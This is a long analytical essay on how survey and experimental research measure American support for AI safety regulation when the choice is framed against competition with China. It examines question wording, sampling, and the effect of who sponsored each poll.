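The project used a one-group pretest-posttest design, in which everyone answers, receives the same treatment and answers again. Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education* that this design can show that a change occurred but not what caused it. Their concern that outside events may cause the change hardly applies to a short interview, but their concern about the effect of answering the same question twice does. The claim about China, the choice between two risks, the question about trust and the repetition itself could each have contributed to the 16-point fall.

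A randomized control group would have removed some of this uncertainty. The pollsters could have asked a random half of the sample unrelated questions instead of the two about China. If support for limits had fallen from 66% to 63% in that half, the effect of the China questions would be the 16-point fall in the main group minus the 3-point fall in the control group, or 13 points.

Even that comparison would not show whether people had a real concern about China or were only responding to the prompt, because the China questions would cause the change in either case. To tell the two apart, the pollsters would have needed more randomly assigned groups, as in later experiments on arguments about an AI race. One group could have read the claim about China together with a reply to it. If support for limits fell much less in that group, the one-sided presentation would explain much of the original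 shift. The pollsters could also have contacted every group again a few weeks later. A lasting difference would suggest that people had found a consideration they cared about, rather than reacted briefly to the questions.

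## Experiments that vary the argument people read

An ordinary poll can show that people who worry about China want fewer limits on AI, but not that the worry changed their minds. They may also be older or follow the news more closely, and either could explain their answers. Asking the same people twice, as in the 2024 survey where support for limits fell by 16 points, removes that problem but leaves the cause of the change uncertain. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads an argument, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the argument is the likely cause. With 500 people in each group and answers near 50%, the margin of error on that difference is 6.2 points, because it combines the errors of both groups.

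Random assignment also makes recruitment matter less. An opt-in panel may contain too many people who like AI rules, but both groups will have too many, so comparing them is still fair. However, the argument might have a larger or smaller effect on people who never join panels.

### The 2018 experiment on a US–China arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested arguments about a race with China in a survey of 2,000 American adults. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey from June 6 to 14, 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that YouGov drew a random sample of the adult population and then found members of its online panel who matched it. Zhang and Dafoe registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which stops researchers from trying many comparisons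 and reporting only those that show an effect.

Everyone read the start of a short news article. According to the article, leading analysts believed that an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. For the 510 people in the control group, the article ended there. The other three groups each read one further message:

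- The nationalism message (505 people) reported that some military and tech leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI, and to work with American tech companies, in order to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning the AI arms race."
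- The war-risk message (493 people) described a fear that both countries would rush to deploy military AI that they did not fully understand or could not control, and that an accident could escalate quickly and involve nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message (492 people) described the same fear in the same words but ended with Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but also thought that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world."

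Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other was that it should make a serious effort to cooperate with China against the dangers of such a race, through measures such as common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

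The table shows how many people in each group agreed and how far the group's average score was from the control group's. The scores and margins of error were calculated from the counts and percentages that Zhang and Dafoe published, leaving out "don't know" answers. The margins don't account for weighting, so the true margins are somewhat wider.

| Message | Agreed: invest more | Difference in score | Agreed: cooperate | Difference in score |
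|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | – | 48.5% | – |
| Nationalism | 47.8% | −0.09 ± 0.15 | 45.9% | −0.11 ± 0.16 |
| War risk | 46.1% | −0.19 ± 0.16 | 50.3% | +0.06 ± 0.16 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | −0.01 ± 0.15 | 51.2% | +0.05 ± 0.16 |

The war-risk message lowered support for military investment, the only one of the six differences larger than its margin of error. The share who agreed was only 3 points lower than in the control group, while the share who disagreed was 20%, compared with 14% in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe describe the effect as a 27% decrease, which is probably the relative fall in the average score. If people who answered "don't know" are given the average score of the whole sample, the score is 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war-risk group, a fall of 27%.

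Even this result could be luck. If none of the messages had any effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would still pass the usual 95% test about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The result is also odd because the common-humanity message contained the same account of the danger but made no difference to support for investment. Perhaps Hawking's more hopeful ending canceled the effect.

The nationalism message is the closest of the three to the argument opponents of AI rules now make, and it did not increase support for military investment. Support was 1.6 points lower than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the message is unlikely to have raised support by more than about 5 points.

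This is compatible with the large shift in 2024. Zhang and Dafoe's control group had already read that the United States was in an arms race with China, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an argument to that news. The voters in 2024 first answered without any mention of China. The first mention of a rival may have a large effect, and further arguments may add little. The experiment asked about weapons spending and diplomacy, so it can't show how the same message would affect support for rules on AI companies.

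Nearly half of the control group agreed that the United States should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages, and 16% disagreed. Nearly half also agreed with investing more in military AI. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people who favored one policy were about as likely as anyone else to favor the other. Some respondents may have wanted the country to arm and negotiate at the same time. Others may have agreed with whatever statement they read. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that a message about the dangers of a race has to explain why the two policies conflict, and suggested testing longer articles or videos.

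The experiment is best used as an early baseline. Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive," and few respondents are likely to have had firm views on AI policy in 2018. The groups were also too small to detect modest effects reliably. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference when answers are near 50% requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05², or roughly 1,570 people per group. With 500 people per group, the smallest difference that can be detected with the same probability is about 9 points.

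### Safety or innovation in seven countries

A more recent experiment varied the policy instead of the argument for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and published the results in July 2026. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare policies made up of several features that a computer combines at random. One of their pairs looked like this:

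| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Developed by | government authorities | technology firms |
| Regulates AI at the | national level | international level |

Each respondent saw nine such pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. A respondent who chooses Proposal 1 here might want safety, trust the government more than tech firms or prefer national rules, and we can't tell which from a single choice. But the features vary independently across more than 128,000 pairs, so proposals that aim at safety are just as likely as the others to involve tech firms or international rules. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the safety aim must be the reason.

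The estimates below show, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a proposal when it had the first feature instead of the second.

| Feature | All seven countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 ± 0.9 | +16.8 ± 1.5 | +1.3 ± 1.4 |
| Government instead of tech firms | +2.9 ± 0.9 | +2.8 ± 1.5 | +10.5 ± 1.5 |
| International instead of national | +2.9 ± 0.8 | +0.4 ± 1.3 | −4.0 ± 1.3 |

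The purpose of the rules mattered far more to Americans than who wrote them or at what level. Adding up the American estimates for the pair above gives Proposal 1 about a 60% chance of beating a randomly drawn rival and Proposal 2 about a 40% chance.

Americans chose about 58% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 42% of those that aimed at innovation, a difference of 16.8 points. This difference understates safety's lead when the two aims competed. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, Americans must have chosen safety about 65% of the time.

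That is a clear preference, though weaker than the 80% to 9% split in Gallup's trade-off question. This may be partly because "technological innovation" is a more attractive alternative than cutting rules on safety and data security, and because Lundgren and Tallberg gave people no "not sure" option. Careless answers probably made the preference look weaker too. About 43% of the American respondents failed an attention check in which they had to select only radio and TikTok from a list of news sources. Across the seven countries, the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed.

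In China the effect of safety was too small to distinguish from zero, but respondents there still supported regulation. Their average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of the seven countries, compared with 5.4 in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. Since Chinese respondents also strongly preferred government to tech firms, they may have trusted the state to keep AI safe whatever the stated purpose of the rules.

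Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, although someone who fears that American rules would help China should find rules that bind both countries more attractive. People in most of the other countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Perhaps few Americans were thinking about a race when they answered. Americans may also have doubted that China would keep an agreement, as most voters did in the 2024 survey.

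Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. Across all seven countries, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with all three. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits the idea that leaders and the public see the choice differently.

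No proposal in the experiment had a stated drawback. Respondents had to choose between safety and innovation as aims, but they read nothing to suggest that pursuing safety would slow American companies or let China take the lead. The introduction to the warfare questions did mention concerns about arms races, and respondents preferred safety there about as strongly as in the other two areas.

### Surveys that present both sides

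Neither experiment directly tests the trade-off between safety rules and the lead over China. Zhang and Dafoe varied arguments about China but did not ask about rules for AI companies, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about rules but did not present China as a rival. A randomized study from 2025 or 2026 that does both is hard to find. Researchers would have to tell a random group of Americans that safety rules could make the country lose its lead, then compare that group's support for the rules with that of the other participants.

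In deliberative surveys, people read information and arguments on both sides before they decide, so the results are harder to dismiss as the opinions of people who never considered the drawbacks. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the version that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses, called a policymaking simulation. Respondents read a briefing, rate how convincing they find each argument, and then give their recommendation. Experts from both sides check that the briefing is balanced and that the arguments are the strongest available.

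The questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, included a proposal to require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an independent body would check the programs for legal violations, bias and weak security. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against.

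One opposing argument was that so much caution would hurt innovation, raise costs for consumers and deprive the country of many of the benefits of AI. It convinced 60% of respondents at least somewhat, including 20% who found it very convincing. A supporting argument was that caution was better "even if it means slowing down some innovation," because cleaning up a mess later would be worse. It convinced 84%, including 40% who found it very convincing. The opposing argument that convinced the most respondents, 69%, was about federal officials building their own political bias into the tests.

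In the end, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. Since 60% had found the innovation argument convincing, at least 39% of adults, or about two-thirds of those it convinced, must have favored the tests anyway. Support was almost the same in February 2024, when Kull and colleagues found 81% in favor among 3,610 registered voters.

These surveys can't show how much any argument changed opinion, because everyone read the same arguments and nobody gave a recommendation before reading them. The description of the proposal compared the tests to those required for new drugs, which probably helped the supporters' case. The tests would apply to AI that makes decisions about individuals, so they have less to do with a race against China than rules on the most powerful AI systems would.

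Respondents to the survey behind the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) read that domestic rules could hurt innovation, but not that the rules would help China in the AI race. The report contrasts its results with the White House's AI Action Plan, which it describes as opposing regulation because regulation would keep the United States from dominating AI globally.

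The survey's questions on weapons came closer to that argument. Respondents considered a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets without a human decision. One argument against it was that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or that signed and cheated, would gain an advantage, and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back." This argument convinced 60% of respondents, but it also included the claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so fear of rivals may not have been what persuaded them.

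The Program for Public Consultation reports that 74% favored the treaty anyway, down from 81% in 2024. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but part of it may come from the change in sample, since the earlier survey covered only registered voters.

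## Polls from 2025 and 2026 that name China in the question

Ordinary polls that mention AI safety and foreign rivals in the same question come closest to testing the argument about China directly. Fox News, the polling firm Change Research and the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, have all published such polls. In each one, more people chose caution or rules than speed, but the pollsters described the choice so differently that their headline figures are hard to compare.

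### Fox News, December 2025

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. Its pollsters drew names at random from a national voter file, so this was a probability sample and its 3-point margin of error is meaningful. A Democratic firm, Beacon Research, and a Republican firm, Shaw & Company Research, jointly directed the poll, which makes wording that favors one party less likely. Interviewers reached 746 people by telephone, and the other 255 answered online after receiving a text message.

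Fox News (2025) asked voters which of two goals should be the "top priority for U.S. policy on artificial intelligence development." Nineteen percent chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations," and 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States." The pollsters varied the order of the two answers.

This question is a weak test of how voters would trade speed against care, because neither option states a drawback. The careful option doesn't mention losing the lead over China, so a voter could reasonably choose it believing that careful development would keep the United States ahead. The option for speed mentions a lead over China but no added danger. The result shows which aim voters put first, but not what they would give up for it.

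The word "careful" also makes the option more appealing, since few people want careless development. "Slower development" would probably have attracted fewer voters. The phrase "within the United States" may have helped too, by contrasting a domestic problem with a foreign contest. Foreign affairs were not these voters' top priority. When Fox asked which of eight issues President Trump should pay more attention to, 2% chose foreign policy, and 17% named it as the issue that deserved less.

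The question's position may have added a little more. Voters had just answered questions about whether AI would increase income inequality and whom they trusted to regulate it. Both subjects bring risks and rules to mind, and neither has much to do with China.

A majority of every group Fox examined preferred caution, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 were more likely to prefer it, while men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over leaned more toward speed.

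### Why almost nobody was unsure

Only 1% of voters in the Fox poll had no opinion on the question, compared with 11% in Gallup's survey, where 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Fox's topline puts "don't know" in parentheses, which by convention marks an answer that interviewers accept but do not offer. The 1% figure therefore does not show that voters had firm views on AI policy.

Other questions in Fox's polls show the same pattern. In October 2020, 22% of voters had no opinion on adding justices to the Supreme Court, but in May 2026 fewer than 0.5% had none. On Trump's handling of foreign policy, the share who said they didn't know fell from 7% in April 2025 to less than 0.5% that December. Voters are unlikely to have made up their minds on nearly all of these subjects, though they may have on some, so Fox's recent polls are evidently good at getting people to pick a side.

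Some of the people who picked a side must hold their view weakly. In the Searchlight Institute's survey, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. People can have sensible opinions about a technology without knowing how it works, but given this much confusion about AI, probably more than 1% of voters have no settled view on how fast to develop it.

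### Fox News without China, May 2026

From May 15 to 18, 2026, the same two firms polled 1,002 registered voters, again drawn from a voter file. This time the question asked what AI regulation should prioritize, and it did not mention China. In the topline from Fox News (2026), 80% chose "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" and 19% chose "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public." Interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one.

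Both options now had a drawback, but as in Gallup's question, the drawback of speed sounds more like a personal danger. The question also offered no option for people who wanted no regulation. Respondents had just been asked how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation, and 78% had called it extremely or very urgent.

The totals almost exactly match December's, but they don't show whether mentioning China makes a difference, because other wording changed too. Removing China and adding a warning about risks to the public should both have raised support for caution. Mentioning slower innovation should have lowered it, and replacing the appealing word "careful" might have too. These effects could have canceled out, or all of them could have been small.

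The results by age suggest that something did change. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 88% of voters aged 65 and over wanted to put the public interest first, compared with 66% of those under 30. In December, the older group had been more inclined toward speed than the younger group. Fox publishes results only for groups of at least 100 people. With 100 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, or 15 with a design effect of 1.85, so a 22-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

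One explanation is that older voters worry about public risk but also care more about staying ahead of China than younger voters do. Naming China in a question would make them weigh the two concerns against each other instead of considering only the risk. This fits the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, in which older voters moved sharply toward speed after questions about China while the youngest hardly moved. But the new warning about public risk might have appealed to older voters by itself. The earlier gap may also have been small enough to be chance, since Balara's December story reports only which way the age groups leaned.

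In May, opinion differed less by party than by age. Among Democrats, 83% put the public interest first, as did 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans. When Fox asked who should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 54% said the tech industry, 51% the federal government and 39% state governments, so the 80% figure doesn't amount to a demand for federal control.

### Coordinating with other countries

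The May poll also asked whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries, which could keep the rules from favoring China, or act independently. Voters split 51% to 49%.

About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and about six in ten Republicans preferred independence. However, ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters conducted the same month for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 77% would support President Trump negotiating a particular kind of AI agreement with China. Another 9% were opposed and 14% were unsure.

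Trump's name probably accounts for part of the difference, since Republicans are more likely to trust a deal that their own president makes. The questions also differed, since "coordinate" could mean adopting rules that Europeans wrote, while a negotiated agreement would put obligations on China. An advocacy group paid for the second poll, which may also have affected the results. Many Republicans who want their country to make its own rules would probably still accept a deal with China, at least if Trump struck it.

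### Change Research and the possible loss of the lead

Slower innovation may not seem like much of a drawback to people who expect little good from AI. In an April 2026 poll, Fox News asked voters whether AI mostly helped or hurt various parts of life. More said it hurt than helped privacy (63% to 13%), job creation (56% to 21%) and the national economy (42% to 27%). The only exception was American competitiveness with other countries, where 38% said AI helped and 32% said it hurt. A pollster who wants to present safety rules as having a serious drawback therefore has good reason to choose a loss of competitiveness.

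Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might mean giving up the American lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The question is much closer than Fox's December question to the argument that opponents of the rules make. Fox presented a lead over China as a benefit of speed, while Change Research presented the possible loss of that lead as a drawback of the rules, so voters who chose the rules had to accept that risk.

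Swartz gives no percentage, and "a majority" could mean 51% or 75%. If it was 51%, the argument about China probably persuades many people who would otherwise want rules, but if it was 75%, it probably persuades few. Swartz also paraphrases the question, so it is unclear how attractive the opposing option was. Readers have to sign up for the firm's data portal to see the full results.

Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even with the lead at stake. Swartz describes stronger support in the firm's March 2025 survey, when majorities in every party preferred stricter rules. Republican support may have fallen below half over the following year, or the mention of China may have pushed it there. Swartz may also have described similar results in different words.

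Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters from March 23 to 28, 2025. According to its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% wanted the government to have "strict rules to make AI safe and fair," even if they slowed innovation. Another 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that made AI riskier, and 18% chose neither.

The firm's earlier article describes the drawback in the March survey as slower innovation, while Swartz's later one describes it as American companies becoming less competitive globally. There may have been two questions, or Swartz may have summarized one loosely. Either way, the 62% is best treated as a response to slower innovation, not as the share who would accept a Chinese lead.

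In the same survey, 65% of voters said it was worthwhile to try to preserve the lead over China, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. Since 62% wanted strict rules, at least 27% of voters (62 + 65 − 100) wanted both. A majority of Republicans supported the rules and 80% supported trying to preserve the lead, so at least 30% of Republicans wanted both.

Swartz reports that a majority of these voters also supported slowing China's AI development. Trade-off questions usually leave out this option, though a country can stay ahead by holding its rival back as well as by moving faster itself. A voter can therefore consistently favor both safety rules at home and limits on the technology that China can buy. Such a policy might fail, and voters had mixed views on whether current policies were working. But a question in which safety rules make the United States lose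 its lead is based on the assumption that the policy would fail.

Voters may also care more about harm that is close to them. *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks* (Balara, 2026) reports a later Fox News poll in which 71% opposed AI data centers in their own area, while 52% supported building them in remote places. For many people, a Chinese lead in AI is also a remote problem, unlike losing their job or privacy.

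### No regulation as the alternative

The Searchlight Institute gave people a starker choice in *Americans Have Mixed Views of AI and an Appetite for Regulation*. 67% preferred regulated AI research, even if it was slower than in other countries, while 15% preferred no regulation, so that the United States could compete. Another 18% chose neither. The question is useful because it gives regulation a real competitive drawback, but the alternative it offers is unrealistic, since hardly anyone in American politics proposes having no AI rules.

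A poll can find a large majority in a divided public if one of the options it offers is extreme. For example, among 100 voters, 35 might want strict rules, 30 moderate rules, 20 light rules and 15 none. If a pollster offers them regulation or no regulation, regulation wins by 85 to 15. If the pollster offers strict or light rules, the 15 who want none will choose light rules. The result is a 50–50 tie if the moderates split evenly. Support for the stricter option is 35 points lower in the second poll, even though the voters' views are the same.

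The extreme alternative in Searchlight's question does not seem to have created most of the majority for rules. Change Research's March 2025 question offered a more moderate alternative, "fewer rules," and the stricter option still received 62%, only 5 points less than in the Searchlight survey. The alternative received 5 points more, and the same share, 18%, chose neither side. A larger difference would be likely if the extreme alternative had created most of Searchlight's majority. The comparison is imperfect because the word "strict" should have lowered support for rules in the Change Research survey, while the warning that fewer rules would make AI riskier should have raised it.

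The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters in the institute's June survey preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and that "no regulation" lost every time. The institute supports AI safety rules, so its choice of alternatives needs some scrutiny. Still, the results suggest that a smaller majority supports rules even when voters are offered milder alternatives.

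In Fox's December poll, 19% of voters chose rapid advancement. When asked whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 11% said that it should not be regulated and 1% had no opinion. At least 7% of voters therefore wanted speed but also named someone to regulate AI. In the Searchlight survey, such people had to choose between regulation and the race with China, so the 15% figure for no regulation probably understates how many Americans put competition first.

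### The questions side by side

For each question, the table shows the four features that pollsters can vary when asking about a trade-off. The last column shows how respondents split between the two sides, excluding those who chose neither.

| Poll | Rival named | Drawback of safety option | Opposing option | Chose neither | Result | Safety share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
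| Change Research, March 2025 | None (mentions competitiveness) | Slower innovation | Moderate: fewer rules, more AI risk | 18% | 62%–20% | 76% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | China, as a reason for speed | None | Moderate: rapid advancement | 1% | 80%–19% | 81% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | China, as a drawback of rules | Possible loss of the lead | Unclear from the paraphrase | – | Majority for rules | – |
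| Fox News, May 2026 | None | Slower innovation | Fairly extreme: innovation despite public risk | Under 1% | 80%–19% | 81% |
| Searchlight Institute | Other countries | Slower research than abroad | Extreme: no regulation | 18% | 67%–15% | 82% |

The headline figures differ mostly because the share of people who chose neither side varied. Support for the safety option ranges from 62% to 80% across the four questions with exact results, but only from 76% to 82% among people who picked a side. If 18% of Fox's voters in December had chosen neither side, and the rest had divided as they did, the result would have been about 66% to 16%, almost the same as Searchlight's. This assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else, which may be wrong, since a mention of China might more easily persuade someone with no firm view.

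The wording can also explain why Change Research found the lowest support in March 2025, even among respondents who chose an option. Its question was the only one of the four to describe the rules as strict, and its alternative kept some rules in place. Both features should reduce support for the safety option. But the difference is only 6 points, and the polls used different samples and took place months apart, so it might have other causes.

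The table can't show how much mentioning China changes people's answers. The only question that presents a Chinese lead as a consequence of safety rules has no exact published result. The Fox polls differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect, and Searchlight combined foreign competition with the most extreme alternative. The similar results might mean that voters care little about the race, or equally that mentioning China lowered support for caution in some questions while other features of those questions raised it. The pattern also isn't universal, since a September 2026 poll found the public split.

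Fox already asks some questions of only half its sample, so it could easily measure the effect by adding "even if China takes the lead" to the question for one half. With 500 voters in each half and support near 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points before weighting, so a shift as large as the one in the 2024 survey would show clearly.

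## Polls paid for by safety advocates, industry and other interests

Many published polls on AI rules come from organizations that want a particular policy. A sponsor can affect the published results in three ways: wording, choice of questions and selective release. A reader can check for all three.

The topline shows the exact wording. A sponsor's choice of questions is harder to judge, because the topline lists only what the pollster asked. Comparing polls from sponsors with opposing aims can help show what each one left out. Readers can check for selective release by comparing the press release with the topline. Warning signs include gaps in the question numbers, a headline figure from a question that the pollster asked twice, and a summary that changes the words respondents saw. These checks cannot reveal a poll that the sponsor never published.

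### The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that TIME describes as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

In the question's wording, the careful approach would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Both options therefore offered an advantage over foreign rivals, so a voter who feared China could reasonably choose either.

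The result was closer when another question named China as a reason for speed. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage in the AI race to stop any country from building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The restrictive option assumed that the United States was ahead and could hold everyone else back, so voters still didn't have to choose between rules and the lead.

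A month earlier, the conservative America's New Majority Project had also found 50% in favor of limits after its questions about China, though 33% chose speed. The two sponsors found the same level of support for restrictions despite having very different aims and asking different questions.

The 2024 results are mainly of historical interest, but advocates still use them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists the poll in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) under a heading that says Americans "overwhelmingly reject" the idea that competition with China justifies leaving AI unregulated. That is a generous reading, since only half of the voters surveyed chose restrictions over outpacing China.

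### What the institute asked in June 2026

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. The table lists the framings in the order respondents saw them, and a ninth question, on international standards, that the institute left out of the range. The last column excludes people who were unsure.

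| Oversight option | Drawback or rival mentioned | Alternative | Result | Share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models | Slower American AI development, government influence | Oppose | 59%–23% | 72% |
| Formal safety review | Slower innovation, red tape, government control | Oppose | 65%–19% | 77% |
| Required review | None | Voluntary review | 65%–22% | 75% |
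| Focus on safety review | Foreign competitors, in the introduction | Focus on rapid development | 69%–19% | 78% |
| Review like that for new drugs | Slower American innovation, in the introduction | Light-touch oversight | 68%–20% | 77% |
| Government-led standards | None | Company-led standards | 62%–24% | 72% |
| Mandatory standards | None | No regulation | 78%–8% | 91% |
| *Shared standards with other countries* | *China developing AI without restrictions* | *Oppose* | *55%–26%* | *68%* |
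| Companies must test models before release | Slower innovation, government control | Oppose | 71%–13% | 85% |

The 78% is the weakest evidence in the table, although the institute features it most prominently. The question described the standards as preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control, and mentioned no drawback. The alternative was no additional rules for developers. In the four forced choices with a milder alternative, support for oversight was between 62% and 69%.

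The AI Policy Institute says in its report that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached." But its topline shows that the questions offering a choice between standards, a ban and no regulation described the policies without any argument against them. Several other questions did include a counterargument, and respondents favored oversight on those too, by smaller margins.

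The comparison with a ban is more useful because it rules out the explanation that the 78% simply chose whatever sounded safest. If they had, many more respondents should have preferred the ban. At least 44% of voters (78 + 66 − 100) chose standards over both extremes. But this comparison also provides little evidence of how people would weigh strict standards against lighter ones.

In the institute's questions about data centers, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57% preferred to ban new data centers in their community. Support for the same ban was 19 points lower, at 38%, when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails.

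### Where China appears in the institute's survey

Only one question in the institute's survey presents China's progress as a drawback of safety standards. It was about working with other countries on shared standards for the most advanced AI. According to the question, opponents say such agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions" and could give foreign governments influence over American companies. Support was 55%, the lowest in the table, and opposition was 26%.

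The mention of China may have contributed to the lower support, but so may the prospect of foreign influence. The supporters' side also had a strong argument, that shared standards would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. The question can't isolate the effect of naming China. It is also about international agreements, while the usual argument in Washington is about American rules for American companies.

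None of the questions about domestic rules asked voters to accept a Chinese lead. The closest was the question about focusing on safety review, which mentioned that some leaders wanted to help companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors." But the answer options did not mention competitors, so voters could choose the review without accepting that the country would fall behind.

The survey's other questions mostly present foreign rivals as a reason for controls. In one, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from the country's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. An opponent of safety rules would have paired strategic advantage with developers' freedom.

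The sponsor influenced this poll through its choice of questions. The institute's report says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. Many opponents of domestic safety rules would consider competition with China the strongest objection, but the institute did not test it. The institute knew the argument, since its report notes that skeptics expect premature rules to "cede strategic ground to China."

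Adding the question about international standards to the eight framings would widen the range of support to 55%–78%. Its result of 55% to 26%, about 2 to 1, would also contradict the institute's statement that oversight always wins by at least 5 to 2. It is reasonable to leave the question out because the eight framings are about federal oversight, and the report gives the result elsewhere.

According to one of the AI Policy Institute's chart titles, every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the chart shows only eight items. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) give lower Republican support for several others: 64% for a review like the one for new drugs, 62% for required review, 61% for government-led standards and 49% for shared international standards, which 33% opposed. The parties were close on the main choice between mandatory standards and no regulation,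 with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards.

Because the institute published the full results, anyone can find these problems. The questions are numbered from 1 to 35 without a gap, so there is no sign that the institute removed an embarrassing one before publication.

### Order, repetition and the panel

Support for testing was 59% in the first question about AI and 71% when the subject came up again 20 questions later. In between, respondents had considered bioweapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. They had also rated three statements in favor of controls, including one asserting a serious risk of losing control of AI. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each statement, though the tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised those figures. The statements may also have influenced later answers.

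But the two questions about testing also described different policies. The first would have government experts test the models, and the second would require companies to run the tests themselves. Democrats' support was 16 points higher for the second policy than for the first, while Republicans' was 7 points higher. An order effect alone would not explain that difference between the parties, which suggests that some Democrats were reluctant to have the Trump administration test the models.

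The institute's report refers to split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different wordings. But in the crosstabs, at least 1,005 of the 1,007 respondents answered every AI question, so the eight framings were not tested this way. Respondents who had already supported a formal review may have supported the next version to be consistent, which could make opinion look steadier than it is.

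The institute also says that it tested its method in 2023 by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and that the results were similar. This is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't show whether the wording influenced the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

The panel company is no sign of bias either. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation also draws respondents from Cint, along with other suppliers, according to its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Careless respondents are a problem on any such panel, but they would probably reduce a large majority, because random answers split evenly. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Even so, only 46% of voters aged 18 to 34 supported compulsory company testing and 32% opposed it, compared with 83% and 4% of those 65 and older. That gap may partly reflect a real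 difference in opinion and partly young respondents who weren't paying attention.

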